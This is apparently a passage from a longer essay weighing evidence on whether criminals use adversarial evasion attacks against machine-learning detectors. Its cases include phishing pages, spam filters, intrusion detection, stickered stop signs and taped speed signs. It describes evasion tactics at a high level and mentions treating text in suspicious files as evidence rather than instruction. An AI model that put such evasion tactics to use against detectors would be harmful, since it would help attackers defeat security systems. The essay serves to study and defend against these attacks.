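For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident caused by a gradient attack or anything else researchers would call an adversarial example.

Apruzzese and colleagues then got data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to people for review. They report that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team also examined a small set of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. Two members of the team later gave a talk, Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), that covers eleven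 tactics phishers use.

According to *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), the detector compares each page's appearance with the genuine pages of many brands. It labels a page as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's pages but isn't on the brand's real site, and as harmless if it resembles none of them. People review the cases in between. Phishers therefore face a constraint much like the malware author's, because a page that looks different enough to escape the detector may no longer convince the victim.

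Most of the evasive pages that Draganovic and colleagues received were crude enough that people would probably have noticed something wrong. They showed both crude and convincing pages to 126 people who did not know that the study was about phishing. Most participants recognised some of the pages as fake, but the best ones fooled nearly everybody, including people who worked with computers. Evidently, some phishers can make pages by hand that both evade the classifier and fool people.

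These pages are an incomplete sample because they came from the detector's middle range of confidence. The reviewers would never have seen a page that the detector accepted with high confidence. A competent attacker using gradients would aim for that level of confidence, as Biggio and colleagues advised in 2013, because a slightly stricter threshold can stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but it could easily have missed sophisticated ones.

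*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying messages that passed every filter at five companies over ten months and that employees then reported. Most belonged to small campaigns, which gave automated systems little data to learn from. This sample is also incomplete because it omits messages that fooled both the filters and the employees.

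An evasion contest in 2021 gave a rare look at how skilled people choose to attack. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which favours the winners' attack, but a criminal who pays for labour might well prefer the third-place team's. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars.

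Attackers also have to get past more than a model. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as long runs of queries. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which layer stopped a message, or even that a model was involved.

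Gradient attacks look even less practical against systems that monitor a company's network for intruders. Outsiders can't normally query such a system, and features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them independently. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that the attacks are especially impractical when the model keeps changing.

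Surveys suggest that few companies treat evasion as urgent. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. When Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners about securing their models, one reply was "Why do so?", which became the title of their 2022 paper. These answers show how companies set their priorities, but they are weak evidence about attacks, because a company that doesn't look for evasion is unlikely to find any.

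### The altered stop sign

The best-known physical evasion attack dates from 2018, when Kevin Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers, somewhat like graffiti, that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The stickers worked in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

The experiment measured how a classifier labelled pictures of road signs and did not test whether a car would stop. A car first has to find the sign in a wide view of the street, using an object detector. Jiajun Lu and colleagues had already found that two standard detectors still recognised an earlier version of the stickered signs. Eykholt and colleagues then designed stickers for one detector, which missed the sign in 63.5 per cent of outdoor frames. If that rate applied throughout a three-second approach at 30 frames a second, the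 detector would still find the sign in about 33 of 90 frames.

Gilmer and colleagues object that a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which works in any light, on any model, and without knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs, perhaps by using a map or watching other traffic. This also gives it some protection against stickers that make a classifier misread a sign.

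An attacker may have reason to alter a road sign rather than remove it. A missing sign affects human drivers, so somebody will probably report it, while a stickered one may stay up for months because people can still read it. An altered sign can also give a car false information. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign, and a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 and began to speed up. Removing the sign would not have had that effect. But a vandal could have found that alteration by guessing.

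### What the record could miss

A successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary classifier error. If a spam filter passes a message, its operator can't easily tell whether the sender computed a gradient, copied a trick from a forum or got lucky. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attackers may be computing gradients even if no one can prove it, and call for research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards.

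*Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier, 2023) says that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on the machine learning in their products within three years. That makes the threat sound more established than the incident database does, but the significance of these attacks depends on who carried them out. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight widely cited "real-world" cases, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that many of the attackers were researchers who intended no harm. Such cases show that products are vulnerable, but not that criminals are exploiting them this way.

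Criminals could still adopt gradient methods if the tools took less work to build. The calculation already takes little computing power. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that most of the work is in building a tool that can produce many varied attacks that share no obvious feature. Language models that write software could reduce that work. The prime-number comment shows how readily attackers copy existing techniques, and a packaged gradient attack might spread in the same way.

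Gradients may not add much to such a tool. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could follow the same procedure as a gradient attack without them, by making random changes and keeping the best ones. The search would be less efficient, but that matters less when computing power is plentiful and queries aren't limited. Raff and colleagues add that malware authors can already buy "packing" tools that scramble a program's contents, and consider these an easier way to get past antivirus software than machine learning.

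### Defences that fit these attacks

Training against small perturbations would do little about most of the attacks recorded here. Hiding a novel in an email is a large change, and a phishing page unlike anything in the training data is a new input rather than a perturbed one. Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, partly because they are less accurate on ordinary inputs. Their break-even calculation is essentially the one Goodfellow suggested for choosing between a defended model and an ordinary one. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of its inputs, a robust model does worse overall once it loses more than about one percentage point of accuracy, even when it handles attacks as well as other inputs.

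That figure treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same calculation allows a loss of about 8.7 points, which is close to the average loss Bunzel measured for defended models on ImageNet. The case for a robust model therefore depends heavily on how much harm an attack does and on whether the training covers the changes attackers really make.

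Robustness to added material would be more useful. In 2018 Inigo Incer and colleagues proposed malware detectors whose maliciousness score never falls when a file gains a feature, so an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless text. For a linear detector, this means allowing no negative weights. The detector can no longer count any feature as evidence that a file is harmless, which usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, and an attacker who can hide the malicious features can still evade it.

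The other defences that fit these attacks mostly change the system around the model. An email service can check the sender and the links as well as the text, and compare what the filter reads with what the recipient sees. Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that treat text inside a suspicious file as evidence and never as an instruction. Raff and colleagues suggest making access costly, for example by requiring a credit card. They also suggest retraining the model often enough that an attack soon goes out of date, and having people check a random sample of its answers. Facebook's layers add delay and uncertainty, which slow trial and error.

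Antivirus software is the main exception. Anyone can buy a copy and test malware on it in private, so query limits and delayed answers offer little protection. Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies for Cylance, and that the same is true for any model that attackers have stolen or can reverse-engineer in private.
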